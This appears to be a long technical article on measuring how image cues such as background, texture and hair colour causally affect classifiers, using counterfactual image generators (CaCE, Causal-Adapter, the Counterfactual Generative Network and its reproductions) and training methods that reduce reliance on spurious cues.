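Turning the ladybug patch grey would show whether its colour mattered in that photograph. To measure how much a cue matters to a classifier in general, researchers make the same change to many pictures and average the change in the output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define this average as

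effect = E[f(image) | do(cue = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(cue = 0)]

where f is the classifier's score for a label and E is an average over pictures. In the first term every picture gets the cue, in the second every picture loses it, and nothing else changes. Leaving out the do gives the plain difference:

difference = E[f(image) | cue = 1] − E[f(image) | cue = 0]

A comparison of pictures that happen to have the cue with pictures that don't also includes the influence of anything else that tends to come with the cue.

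### A worked example

Suppose that a classifier's score for "cow" is

score = 0.5 × shape + 0.4 × grass

where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Half of the pictures show a cow shape. Grass appears in 90% of those and in 10% of the others.

Among pictures with grass, 90% have a cow shape, so the average score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.85. Among pictures without grass, 10% have a cow shape, so the average is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The difference between the two groups is 0.80. Half of all the pictures have a cow shape, so adding grass to every picture gives an average of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.65. Removing grass from every picture gives 0.25, so the effect of grass is 0.4.

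The example can be extended with a fence whose presence matches that of grass in 90% of pictures, whatever the shape. The fence has no effect on the score. But pictures with a fence have an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.13 for pictures without one, because 90% of the pictures with a fence have grass and 82% have a cow shape.

| Cue | Plain difference | Causal concept effect |
|---|---|---|
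| Cow shape | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Grass | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Fence | 0.64 | 0 |

In this example, comparing only pictures with the same shape and grass would also show that the fence is irrelevant. Goyal and colleagues change the pictures instead. They doubt that such comparisons work for real photographs, because nobody can list everything that varies along with a cue.

### Tests where the true effect is known

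Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with colour as the cue. They had drawn the bars themselves, so they could recolour each one exactly and calculate the true effect of colour. They did the same for photographs of bathrooms and showers with a cut-out object pasted into some of them.

They then estimated the effect as if they couldn't redraw anything, using a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. One estimate compares two generated pictures that share a code and differ only in the cue. The other compares a real picture with a generated version in which the cue is flipped.

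| Cue, with its share in each class | True effect | Two generated pictures | Real and generated | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bar, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red bar, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

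The classifier in the top row ignores colour, and its plain difference of 0.21 is almost exactly what the 60/40 split produces by itself. Comparing generated pictures with each other gave figures close to the true effect throughout, but comparing real pictures with generated ones often gave far too low a figure. One likely reason is that the VAE alters every picture it rebuilds, so two generated pictures share alterations that a real picture lacks.

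The true effect is not known for real faces, so Goyal and colleagues changed hair colour with a second generator, StarGAN, and got results similar to the VAE's. This is weaker evidence than the bars experiment, because two generators trained on similar photographs could make the same mistake.

They also propose two checks on any generator. Changing the label itself, such as turning a 3 into an 8, should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random tag should have none. On coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 for the label and 0.003 for the tag. The label's effect could be at most 0.2, because the score is the average size of the change across ten probabilities, and at most one falls by 1 while another rises by 1. If a generator fails either check, its estimates are probably badly wrong, but they can still be wrong if it passes both.

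### Editing a picture in three steps

Most causal image editors follow Judea Pearl's three steps, which would also be used to move the cow from the meadow onto sand. One example image shows a pendulum, a lamp and the pendulum's shadow.

1. *Abduction.* Infer the noise. If the model predicts a shadow 10 cm long for this lamp position and the picture shows 11 cm, the noise is +1 cm.
2. *Action.* Move the lamp.
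3. *Prediction.* Recompute the shadow with the same noise. If the model predicts 14 cm for the new lamp position, the shadow becomes 15 cm long.

For a whole image, Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference*, write the procedure as

x′ = G(E(x, a), a′)

The encoder E takes the image x and its attributes a, and recovers what the attributes don't account for. For a handwritten digit with known thickness and slant, this is roughly the writer's style. The generator G then produces an image with the same style and the new attributes a′.

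*Causal-Adapter* (2026) does this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The generator's weights stay fixed, and a smaller network is trained to feed it the attributes. The user supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others. To make a face older, the system runs the diffusion process backwards from the photograph to noise, changes the age, updates the beard and baldness according to the graph, and runs the process forwards from the same noise.

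When no change was requested, the generator reproduced celebrity faces much more closely than three older kinds of generator did (an LPIPS distance of 0.017, compared with 0.122 for the next best). It was less reliable at making requested changes. Separate classifiers checked the edited faces, with F1 scores of 99.9 for gender, 58.5 for age and 52.1 for beards. A score of 100 means that the classifiers found every requested value and made no false detections. Estimating the effect of beards from such pictures would therefore mean averaging over some edits that hadn't worked.

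Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, proved that images and their labels alone cannot determine what a counterfactual image should look like, and that even knowing the causal relations may not be enough. Better generators won't remove this limit, so the paper settles for approximations that preserve the features a user cares about. If an edit changes a classifier's output, it is therefore still uncertain whether the named cue or something else in the edit was responsible.

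### Whether the change is enough to flip the label

An average change in score doesn't show how often the label changes. If adding a cue raises every score from 0.45 to 0.55, the effect is only 0.1 but every label flips. If it raises every score from 0.1 to 0.4, the effect is 0.3 and no label flips.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, measure flips instead. Their framework joins a causal model of the named cues, a generator that turns cues into pictures, and the classifier. For a cue that currently has the value c and a classifier that currently answers y, they calculate

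probability of sufficiency = P(answer would be y′ under do(cue = c′) | cue = c, answer = y)

One experiment applied this method to a ResNet-50 that labels celebrity photographs "young" or "old", using StarGAN to edit the images. The table covers pictures the network had labelled "young".

| Change | Probability that the label becomes "old" |
|---|---|
| Make the person old | 0.972 |
| Make the hair grey | 0.318 |
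| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove make-up | 0.000 |

The figure for grey hair combines very different results for men and women. Grey hair changed the label for 58.0% of the 519 men but only 18.1% of the 986 women. Among men already wearing glasses, it changed the label for 81.4%, though there were only 43 of them. Glasses alone had almost no effect, so they may matter only in combination with grey hair.

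### Total and direct effects

Making a face older also tends to grey its hair. The *total effect* of age on the classifier includes the effect of this greying, while the *direct effect* is the effect of age with hair colour held fixed. Goyal and colleagues define their measure with all other concepts held fixed, so it gives a direct effect. Bjøru and colleagues let age influence both grey hair and glasses.

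The total and direct effects differ for one young woman in the paper's examples. When StarGAN made her old but left out grey hair and glasses, the classifier still labelled her "young", so the direct effect on her label is zero. Adding grey hair, glasses or both changed the label to "old". Under the causal model, she would have had a 12.1% chance of having grey hair or glasses if she had been old, so the total probability of sufficiency is 0.121. Over all the pictures, the total effect (0.972) and the direct effect (0.966) were nearly equal, presumably because wrinkles and other signs of age were usually enough to change the label.

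Make-up mattered more for a classifier of attractiveness. Adding make-up to images of young women the classifier had labelled unattractive changed the label with probability 0.410 when the make-up could also alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 when it could not.

Bjøru and colleagues prefer total effects because a direct effect depends on which other cues the researcher lists. The whole effect of age is direct if age is the only cue listed, but its direct effect is zero if every visible sign of age is listed too. This is a good argument for using total effects to answer questions about people, such as how the classifier would have treated someone had they been older. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on grey hair has a narrower question, and should change the hair while keeping the face the same. A published effect of either kind means little without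 a list of what was held fixed.

### Changing a cue gradually

Comparing a classifier's predictions for only two hair colours, such as brown and white, can miss an effect of hair colour. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give the example of an age classifier that predicts an older person as the hair turns grey, but a younger one once it is white, because some young people bleach their hair.

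They use a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". At each step of generation, the model predicts the noise to remove:

guided prediction = p₀ + s × (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₀ is its prediction without the instruction, p₁ is its prediction with the instruction, and s is the strength of the edit. Raising s from 1 to 15 gives a series of pictures in which the fur gradually darkens. The score is the average size of the change in the classifier's output from one picture to the next.

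Suppose the probability of "young" along such a series is 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The two ends differ by 0.1, but the average step is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.225. The average step size also ignores direction. If an edit raises the output by 0.3 in one picture and lowers it by 0.3 in another, the causal concept effect is zero, but the average step size is not.

Penzel and Denzler trained one network on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light dog changed the label given by both biased networks but not by the ordinary one. The scores for that dog were surprisingly close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, so the label changes were more informative than the scores. The gap was clearer over all the dark-furred cats in the test set, with scores of 0.0047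 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the ordinary one.

To rule out random fluctuation, a permutation test shuffled the order of the outputs 10,000 times and compared the original score with the scores from the shuffled outputs. Darkening the dog's background had a significant effect in every network, even though its score never exceeded 0.0006. A significant result therefore shows that the output changes systematically with the cue, but the change can be tiny.

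Images can also be edited without a generator. Some collections of skin pictures include coloured patches next to harmless moles but not next to melanomas, which are cancers. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended such patches into pictures of melanomas. A small ResNet trained on the biased data scored 0.0053, and on average its prediction changed from melanoma to harmless mole. The same network trained without patches scored 0.0006. They also filmed toy animals on a turntable, which avothe risk of distortion by an image generator, and gave the pictures to CLIP. The pictures matched the right name best when they showed the animal from the side, and worst from the front or back.

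Penzel and Denzler report that their score predicts more accurately than heatmaps whether an edit will flip a label, with accuracies of 82% to 84% for the biased cat-and-dog networks, compared with 57% to 68% for six heatmap methods. The comparison favors their score because it uses the classifier's outputs during the edit, which already show whether the label flips, while they judged heatmaps by how much the map changed between the original and the edited picture.

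### Edits that change more than the cue

All these methods need somebody to name a cue. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) uses a vision-language model to list candidate cues for a type of picture, from broad ones such as "beard" to narrow ones such as "goatee". A diffusion model adds each cue to a set of pictures, and the method searches for the cues that most affect the classifier's score. This saves people from listing cues by hand, but a cue can also rank highly because its edit changes more of the picture than other edits do.

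Edits meant to change one cue often change others too. In a test of *Causal-Adapter* without its full training method, adding a beard to a woman also made her face more masculine, and making someone bald also changed their skin colour or age. In an earlier version of their paper, Penzel and Denzler (2025) describe instructing an image editor to darken or brighten only the background. In one case the background barely changed but the animal did, and in another the editor replaced the animal. Penzel and Denzler switched to a simple filter that darkens or brightens pixels near the edges of the image. At strong settings, the ordinary network then classified some dogs as cats, possibly because the filter also altered the animal.

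Researchers usually check edited pictures with a few standard measures, which *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) brings together with some of its own:

- Composition: does the picture stay the same when the editor is told to change nothing?
- Effectiveness: does a separate classifier find the requested change?
- Reversibility: does undoing the change restore the original?
- Minimality: do the other attributes stay as they were?
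- Realism: do the edited pictures resemble real ones?

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor can score perfectly on composition and reversibility by always returning the original picture. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out composition as ill-defined for editors that amplify an instruction in the way described above.

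Effectiveness can also mislead, because the checking classifier may have learned the same associations as the editor. If beards and square jaws go together in its training data, it may detect a beard because the jaw is square. According to *Causal-Adapter*, one rival generator tuned against classifiers scored well on effectiveness but left artefacts that reflected those classifiers' biases. People therefore need to look at a sample of the edits, ideally without knowing how the classifier under test responded.

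Even an edit that looks right can leave traces that affect the classifier's output. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that StarGAN's grey-haired faces were lower in quality than its other faces, which may have contributed to the flips. StarGAN also has only two age categories, so a person close to the boundary can come out younger even when the age setting is unchanged. A useful control is to pass each picture through the editor with its cues unchanged, then compare the edited version with that output instead of the original photograph. Mixed-Same serves the same purpose for pasted backgrounds. This control won't catch a flaw that appears only when the cue changes, such as badly drawn grey hair, so the test is worth repeating with a different editor or a pasted patch.

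### When the causal graph is wrong

A total effect also depends on the assumed graph. *Causal-Adapter* tested this on the pendulum pictures, where the laws of physics determine the right answer. The table shows the average error in each quantity after moving the lamp.

| Graph | Pendulum angle | Lamp position | Shadow length | Shadow position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 0.173 | 0.235 | 0.155 |
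| Wrong | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.104 | 0.033 |
| Correct | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.033 |

Without a graph, moving the lamp also moved the pendulum, because the two were correlated in the training pictures. The wrong graph did almost as well as the correct one on two of the four quantities, but doubled the error in shadow length. Such an error would be hard to notice in pictures of faces, where nobody knows the true values.

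Some recent systems use a language model to build some or all of the causal graph. In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), a vision-language model takes an image, proposes the causes and effects in it, and selects which to change. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to set the direction of some links. Their graph for attractiveness includes a link from gender to smiling. They concede that this link may come from social expectations or from how the photographs were collected. If it comes only from how they were collected, changing gender should not change the smile. Recalculating the effect with and without each doubtful link shows whether that link changes the result.

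Even the right graph doesn't determine the answer to every counterfactual. In an invented example, 20% of young people and 50% of old people wear glasses, and age is the only reason for the difference. These figures fit more than one answer to how likely a young person without glasses would be to wear them if old. If everyone who wears glasses when young would also wear them when old, the extra 30% must come from the 80% without glasses, which gives 37.5%. If none of them would, all 50% must come from that 80%, which gives 62.5%.

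Bjøru and colleagues calculate such bounds for their classifiers. For making a "young" face old, the probability of sufficiency is between 0.970 and 0.973, so the missing knowledge barely affects the estimate. For make-up and attractiveness, it is between 0.401 and 0.442, which excludes the direct figure of 0.353. They warn that for rare combinations of cues the bounds can run from 0 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the graph is correct, so it can't detect missing or reversed links.

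## Generating images with independent shape, texture and background

An image editor can change a person's hair colour because people have labelled that attribute in thousands of faces. Photographs rarely have separate labels for shape and texture, and almost every zebra in ImageNet has both a zebra's outline and its stripes. Sauer and Geiger built the Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN), which generates shape, texture and background separately, using class labels and networks that other researchers had already trained. They then trained classifiers on its images, such as a triumphal arch with elephant skin.

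### Why ordinary generators mix the cues

A generator usually reproduces the combinations of features in its training data. If every zero in a set of coloured digits is red, a VAE trained on that set can't generate a green zero. Sauer and Geiger found that changing one number in the VAE's latent code altered colour and shape together.

A code in which each number controls one factor is called disentangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee such a code from unlabelled pictures alone. Suppose that shape s and texture t are independent draws from the same bell curve, and define

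a = (s + t) / √2 and b = (s − t) / √2

Then a and b are also independent draws from that bell curve, and together they determine s and t. A generator controlled by a and b can produce exactly the same collection of pictures as one controlled by s and t, but changing a alters both shape and texture. You can't tell from the pictures which generator produced them. The theorem constructs such mixtures for any two or more independent factors that vary continuously.

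Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random starting values and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the structure of real data may favour the right solution. Still, a generator needs some built-in assumption about what separates one cue from another.

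### Three generators and a fixed formula

The CGN relies on the assumption of independent mechanisms, which holds that separate modules produce an image and that changing one module leaves the others as they were. The cues themselves may still be correlated. Cows and grass can appear together in every photograph even though replacing the cow would not change how grass looks. Sauer and Geiger write the process as a structural causal model:

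```
mask m       := shape generator(label 1, noise 1)
foreground f := texture generator(label 2, noise 2)
background b := background generator(label 3, noise 3)
image x      := m * f + (1 − m) * b
```

The last line applies to each pixel separately. The mask is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and the foreground covers the whole canvas with texture. If a pixel at the object's edge has a mask value of 0.75, a foreground brightness of 200 and a background brightness of 40, its final brightness is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. The formula is fixed, so training changes only the three generators.

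For ImageNet, each generator starts as a copy of BigGAN, a GAN that can generate images of any of the 1,000 classes. During training, all three receive the same label and noise, and their combined image has to match the one the original BigGAN generates from the same inputs. This stage uses no real photographs. Several losses make the copies specialise, and two of these losses use U2-Net, a network that finds the most prominent object in an image.

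| Loss | What keeps it low | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The combined image resembles BigGAN's picture. | The parts don't combine into a recognisable image. |
| Binary mask | Mask values are close to 0 or 1. | Object and background blend into each other. |
| Mask size | The object covers 10% to 90% of the picture. | One generator draws everything. |
| Texture | The foreground resembles patches taken from the object. | The foreground contains an outline or scenery. |
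| Background | U2-Net finds no prominent object in the background. | The object stays in the background. |

The binary loss for a mask value m is −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m), which is 1 bit at m = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at m = 0.99. For the texture loss, the program takes 36 patches, each 15 pixels wide, from the areas where the mask is closest to 1. It arranges them in a 6 × 6 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture.

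The published formula for the mask-size loss seems to contain an error. With τ = 0.1, it reads

max(0, τ − average mask) + max(0, average mask − τ)

which would push every object towards exactly 10% of the picture. The stated range of 10% to 90% requires 1 − τ in the second term.

Sauer and Geiger removed each loss in turn, but removed the two mask losses together. They measured the Inception score, which rises when a separate classifier labels each picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes.

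| Loss removed | Inception score | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|
| Both mask losses | 85.9 | 0.2 |
| Texture | 198.4 | 0.9 |
| Background | 195.6 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 38.4 | 0.3 |
| None | 130.2 | 0.3 |
| Original BigGAN, for comparison | 202.9 | – |

Two of the failures had higher Inception scores than the full system. Without the texture loss, the mask covered almost the whole picture, and the texture generator could reproduce BigGAN's output. The Inception score therefore measures realism and doesn't show whether the cues are separate.

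After training, each generator can receive its own label. The Autonomous Vision Group, the researchers' lab, explains that a user can see how an object would look with a cheetah's coat by passing "cheetah" to the texture generator and leaving the other inputs unchanged. With three generators and 1,000 classes, a user can choose from a billion combinations of labels. Some of the images come out badly. For example, the texture generator produces mostly sky for a small bird high in the sky, and a dog's snout sometimes remains in the background.

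### A classifier with one head per cue

Sauer and Geiger trained a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of ImageNet photographs and counterfactual images. The network has three final layers, called heads, one each for shape, texture and background. The heads share all the earlier layers. For a picture with an ostrich's shape, a strawberry's texture and an underwater background, the shape head should predict "ostrich" and the texture head "strawberry". Because the program picks the three labels independently, the other two cues don't help a head predict its label. On real photographs, the network averages the heads' scores to give one label.

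For handwritten digits, a simpler classifier has one output and learns only the shape generator's label. The hardest test was Wildlife MNIST, in which each digit class has its own striped texture and veined background during training, but both are random in the test images. The table gives test accuracy, and guessing would score 10%.

| Training | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Wildlife MNIST |
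|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original pictures and ordinary GAN pictures | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original pictures and CGN pictures | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Ordinary generated pictures hardly helped, so the gain came from the new combinations and not just from extra data.

On ImageNet cue-conflict images, shape bias was 54.8% for the shape head, 16.7% for the texture head and 22.9% for the background head, compared with 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training moved the shape and texture heads in the intended directions. The images have no separate background cue, so they don't test the background head. Averaging the heads gave an ImageNet accuracy of 74.0%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Sauer and Geiger don't report the shape bias of this average, which determines the classifier's final label.

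They also tested the averaged classifier on ImageNet-9, the set with swapped backgrounds.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 points |
| ImageNet and CGN pictures | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 points |

The gap in accuracy between backgrounds of the object's own class and random backgrounds shrank by 4.0 points. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on own-class backgrounds and rose by 1.2 on random ones. Some loss on own-class backgrounds is expected when a classifier stops using them as evidence. But a developer who needs correct labels in unusual places gains only 1.2 points, which is small enough to be partly chance.

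### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments: Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022) in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, and Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022) in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*. Neither had the resources to train classifiers on all of ImageNet, so both used a version with about 35,000 training images. The results below use Sauer and Geiger's published generators.

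| Result | Sauer and Geiger | Bagad and colleagues | Ankit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife MNIST, CGN pictures only | – | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| Wildlife MNIST, original pictures added | 85.7% | 62.8% | 88.4% |
| Shape bias of the shape head | 54.8% | 49.1% | 47.0% |
| Shape bias of the texture head | 16.7% | 20.5% | 37.0% |
| Shape bias of the background head | 22.9% | 25.7% | 47.0% |
| Background gap | 3.3 points | 4.9 points | 1.7 points |

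Bagad and colleagues could recognise the three cues in the published generator's ImageNet pictures but called the pictures highly unrealistic. Training a new generator on digits was less reliable. Some of Bagad and colleagues' masks collapsed into a dark disc with a white border until they added a loss penalising mask pixels near the edge of the picture. When Ankit and colleagues trained their own generators, accuracy on Wildlife MNIST fell to between 73% and 75%. On coloured digits, it fell to 69% with original pictures and 44% without them.

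Sauer and Geiger used the average mask value to show that the texture loss is needed, reporting a value of 0.9 without it. When Bagad and colleagues removed the loss, the value was 0.4, so the mask did not collapse. The textures still contained scenery, however, which supports the need for the loss but not the use of the mask value to demonstrate it.

Both groups confirmed a large improvement in accuracy on digits over ordinary training. They disagree about whether including the original pictures helps. The paper describes training on both original and CGN-generated pictures, but Bagad and colleagues found that the published code used only the generated ones.

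**Control over shape and texture.** Bagad and colleagues found the same pattern across the heads. Ankit and colleagues found no increase in shape bias, since their ordinary network already scored 48.1%. That is more than twice the usual figure for a ResNet-50, so their set-up probably differed importantly. Bagad and colleagues also examined heatmaps and labels, which suggest a problem with averaging the heads. In most of the counterfactual images they looked at, the shape head was right but the texture and background heads outweighed it.

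**Less reliance on the background.** Bagad and colleagues found a gap of 4.9 points but did not train an ordinary network on the same small dataset for comparison. The networks of Ankit and colleagues scored between 6% and 14% on images with swapped backgrounds, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes, so their gaps are uninformative.

Bagad and colleagues' classifier did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 in three further tests on unusual photographs, sketches and stylised pictures. On sketches, its accuracy was 11.8%, compared with 24.1% for the ResNet-50. But they had retrained their classifier on the small dataset, and it was also less accurate on ordinary pictures (56.8% compared with 75.6%). Ankit and colleagues' classifier reached 90.3% on its training pictures and 11.4% on test pictures, which suggests that its training had failed.

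Sauer and Geiger report that training the ImageNet generator took 12 hours on one graphics card. Bagad and colleagues and Ankit and colleagues both estimated well over 100 hours with the default settings. Bagad and colleagues used settings from a second configuration file and needed about 20 hours, while Ankit and colleagues didn't attempt the run.

### What the method assumes about causes

Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that they assume images consist of shape, texture and background. A fixed formula enforces this structure, so the CGN doesn't discover it. The formula describes a collage, so the object and the background can't cast light or shadow on each other. Sauer and Geiger also expect the method to fail on scenes with several objects and on medical images without a clear foreground.

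In the digit experiments, the researchers trained the classifier on the shape generator's label, having already decided that shape was the right cue. They compared the result with two other methods. The first, invariant risk minimization, is designed to find a rule that holds across several sets of pictures, without being given the right cue. It scored 11.3% on Wildlife MNIST with two sets and 76.8% with five. In all but one of those sets, some pictures broke the link between texture and label, whereas the CGN's training data had no such counterexamples. So each method had information that the other lacked. The second method, Learning Not to Learn, was given colour as the spurious cue but still scored only 11.5%.

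Sauer and Geiger also tried to identify the right cue from the data. They used CGN-generated images of coloured digits to train three classifiers, each for a single cue, and evaluated them on test sets in which colour matched the label to different degrees.

| Colours match the label | Shape classifier | Object-colour classifier | Background-colour classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.1% | 58.7% | 82.5% |
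| 95% | 85.1% | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| 100% | 85.1% | 65.1% | 90.2% |

Only the shape classifier's accuracy stayed constant, so shape is the cue with a stable link to the label. The background classifier was the most accurate in two of the three sets, so picking the cue with the best score would have wrongly selected background in those sets. Researchers don't have to name the right cue in advance to use this test, but the three cues must already be separate, and the test assumes that a stable link is causal.

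"Shape" in the CGN also means only an object's silhouette, which is all that a mask records. The texture patches are big enough to contain an eye, and the researchers deliberately preserve such local structure on ImageNet. The texture generator also controls colour. A classifier trained on the shape label therefore learns to use outlines, while local shape, colour and surface pattern all count as texture.

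### Newer generators and real photographs

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that, across fourteen text-to-image generators, progress in appearance and in following prompts did not produce better training data for classifiers. Overall layout improved, but fine detail deteriorated and the pictures became less varied. This is a reason to doubt Sauer and Geiger's expectation that better image generators would improve their results. The experiments didn't involve the CGN, but a texture generator built from a newer text-to-image model could inherit these weaknesses.

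Diffusion models don't separate cues automatically either. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, trained one on coloured digits with some combinations of digit and colour missing. When they combined its separate predictions for digit and colour to request a missing combination, only 7.4% of the pictures had both properties. They then added a loss based on independent mechanisms, which favours

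s(digit, colour) − s(none) = [s(digit) − s(none)] + [s(colour) − s(none)]

where s is the direction in which the model changes a noisy picture under a given request. The digit and colour together should have the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. This raised the success rate to 52.4%. On celebrity photographs, with smiling men left out of training, a direct request for a smiling man succeeded 8.6% of the time, up from 2.5%. Combining separate requests for "smiling" and "male" worked slightly less often than before. The method also needs a label for every property, which the CGN was designed to avoid.

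*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) edits a picture's numerical description along one direction at a time, and a diffusion model draws the result. The directions can come from labels or from a statistical method that finds where the descriptions vary most, but the statistical directions needn't match any cue. In one test, a small square's brightness determined the label, and the background's brightness matched the label in 98% of the training pictures. Retraining on edited pictures closed 83% of the gap to perfect accuracy with labelled directions and 76% with unlabelled ones. But the researchers had trained the network that produced the descriptions to measure both brightnesses, so the 76% result isn't evidence that the method can separate unlabelled cues in photographs.

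*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closer to separating shape from appearance. Its method removes the background, extracts the object's edges and uses them to preserve the object's structure during the middle steps of generation. Edges can include contours inside the object, which a CGN mask leaves out. The method is meant for generating images of unusual objects, such as ones with unexpected textures, not for training classifiers.

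For the background alone, real photographs may be a better source than a generator. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) cuts objects out of ImageNet pictures, fills the holes, and pastes each object at a random position on another filled background. In one comparison, a small vision transformer reached 43.0% accuracy when the backgrounds still contained their original objects and 68.7% when the holes were filled. Mixing in unaltered photographs and making a few smaller changes raised accuracy to 81.4%, compared with 79.1% for training without the method.

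This method narrowed the transformers' background gap mostly by making them more accurate on unusual backgrounds, whereas the CGN narrowed it mostly by lowering accuracy on familiar ones. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy also rose slightly, from 78.3% to 78.8%. But each object keeps its texture when it is moved to a new background, so a classifier trained this way can still recognise a zebra by its stripes alone.

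## Training a classifier to use the intended cues

A classifier that recognises zebras by their stripes alone will keep doing so unless its training makes stripes unreliable or rewards it for using something else. Methods for doing this differ mainly in whether the developer must know the misleading cue, the group each training picture belongs to, or only where the pictures came from.

### When the developer knows the misleading cue

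Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by using a fast style-transfer network to repaint every ImageNet picture once, in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. They left the labels unchanged. The repainted pictures keep most of their contours, but their textures no longer predict the label.

Tests of BagNets, the CNNs that see only small patches, confirm this. The version limited to patches 9 pixels wide put the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10.0% of stylized ones. A ResNet-50, which has no such limit on patch size, did so for 79.0% of the stylized pictures.

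| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The network in the second row has a shape bias of 81%, and this preference for shape lowered its ordinary accuracy by 16 points. The network in the last row avoids that loss, but it also trained for much longer than the one in the first row, which may explain part of its small advantage.

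Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, tried to randomise viewpoint, background and context without naming each one. In their example, hands often appear in pictures of ladles but don't make something a ladle. They looked for the 60 main directions in which the internal features of an image generator vary. Moving along one of these directions tends to produce the same change, such as a new viewpoint, in every class. They chose directions and distances at random, regardless of class, and added the resulting pictures to the training set.

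The classifiers were tested on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to break the usual links between objects and their backgrounds, contexts and viewpoints. Corruption error measures mistakes on pictures damaged by noise, blur, weather effects and the like, on a scale where AlexNet's error is 100.

| Training of ResNet-18 | ObjectNet accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20.5% | 87.2 |
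| With stylized pictures | 18.4% | 80.8 |
| With ordinary generated pictures | 20.6% | 86.5 |
| With random changes along shared directions | 22.1% | 74.7 |

Ordinary generated pictures again hardly helped. The random changes did better, but their gain on ObjectNet is small. With them, the accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-152, rose from 30.0% to 34.7%, but that network also trained for 40 extra passes through the data. With the same extra training, ordinary generated pictures gave 33.2%, so the random changes account for only about 1.5 points.

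Mao and colleagues also prove that their changes narrow the range of possible values for a picture's causal effect on its label. The range's width is 1 minus the picture's probability. Any particular photograph has a minute probability, so the range still runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. The method also assumes that whatever varies in the same way across classes is irrelevant, which would be wrong for fungi that grow only in certain places.

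Training on random backgrounds and on counterfactual images, both described earlier, also requires the developer to decide in advance which cues to vary.

### When the training pictures have group labels

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographed birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Label and background together define four groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

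Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on such a small group. In this invented test set, classifier A relies on the background and classifier B on the bird.

| Group | Pictures | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 99% | 93% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 80% | 90% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 97% | 91% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 50% | 88% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 95.2% | 92.2% |

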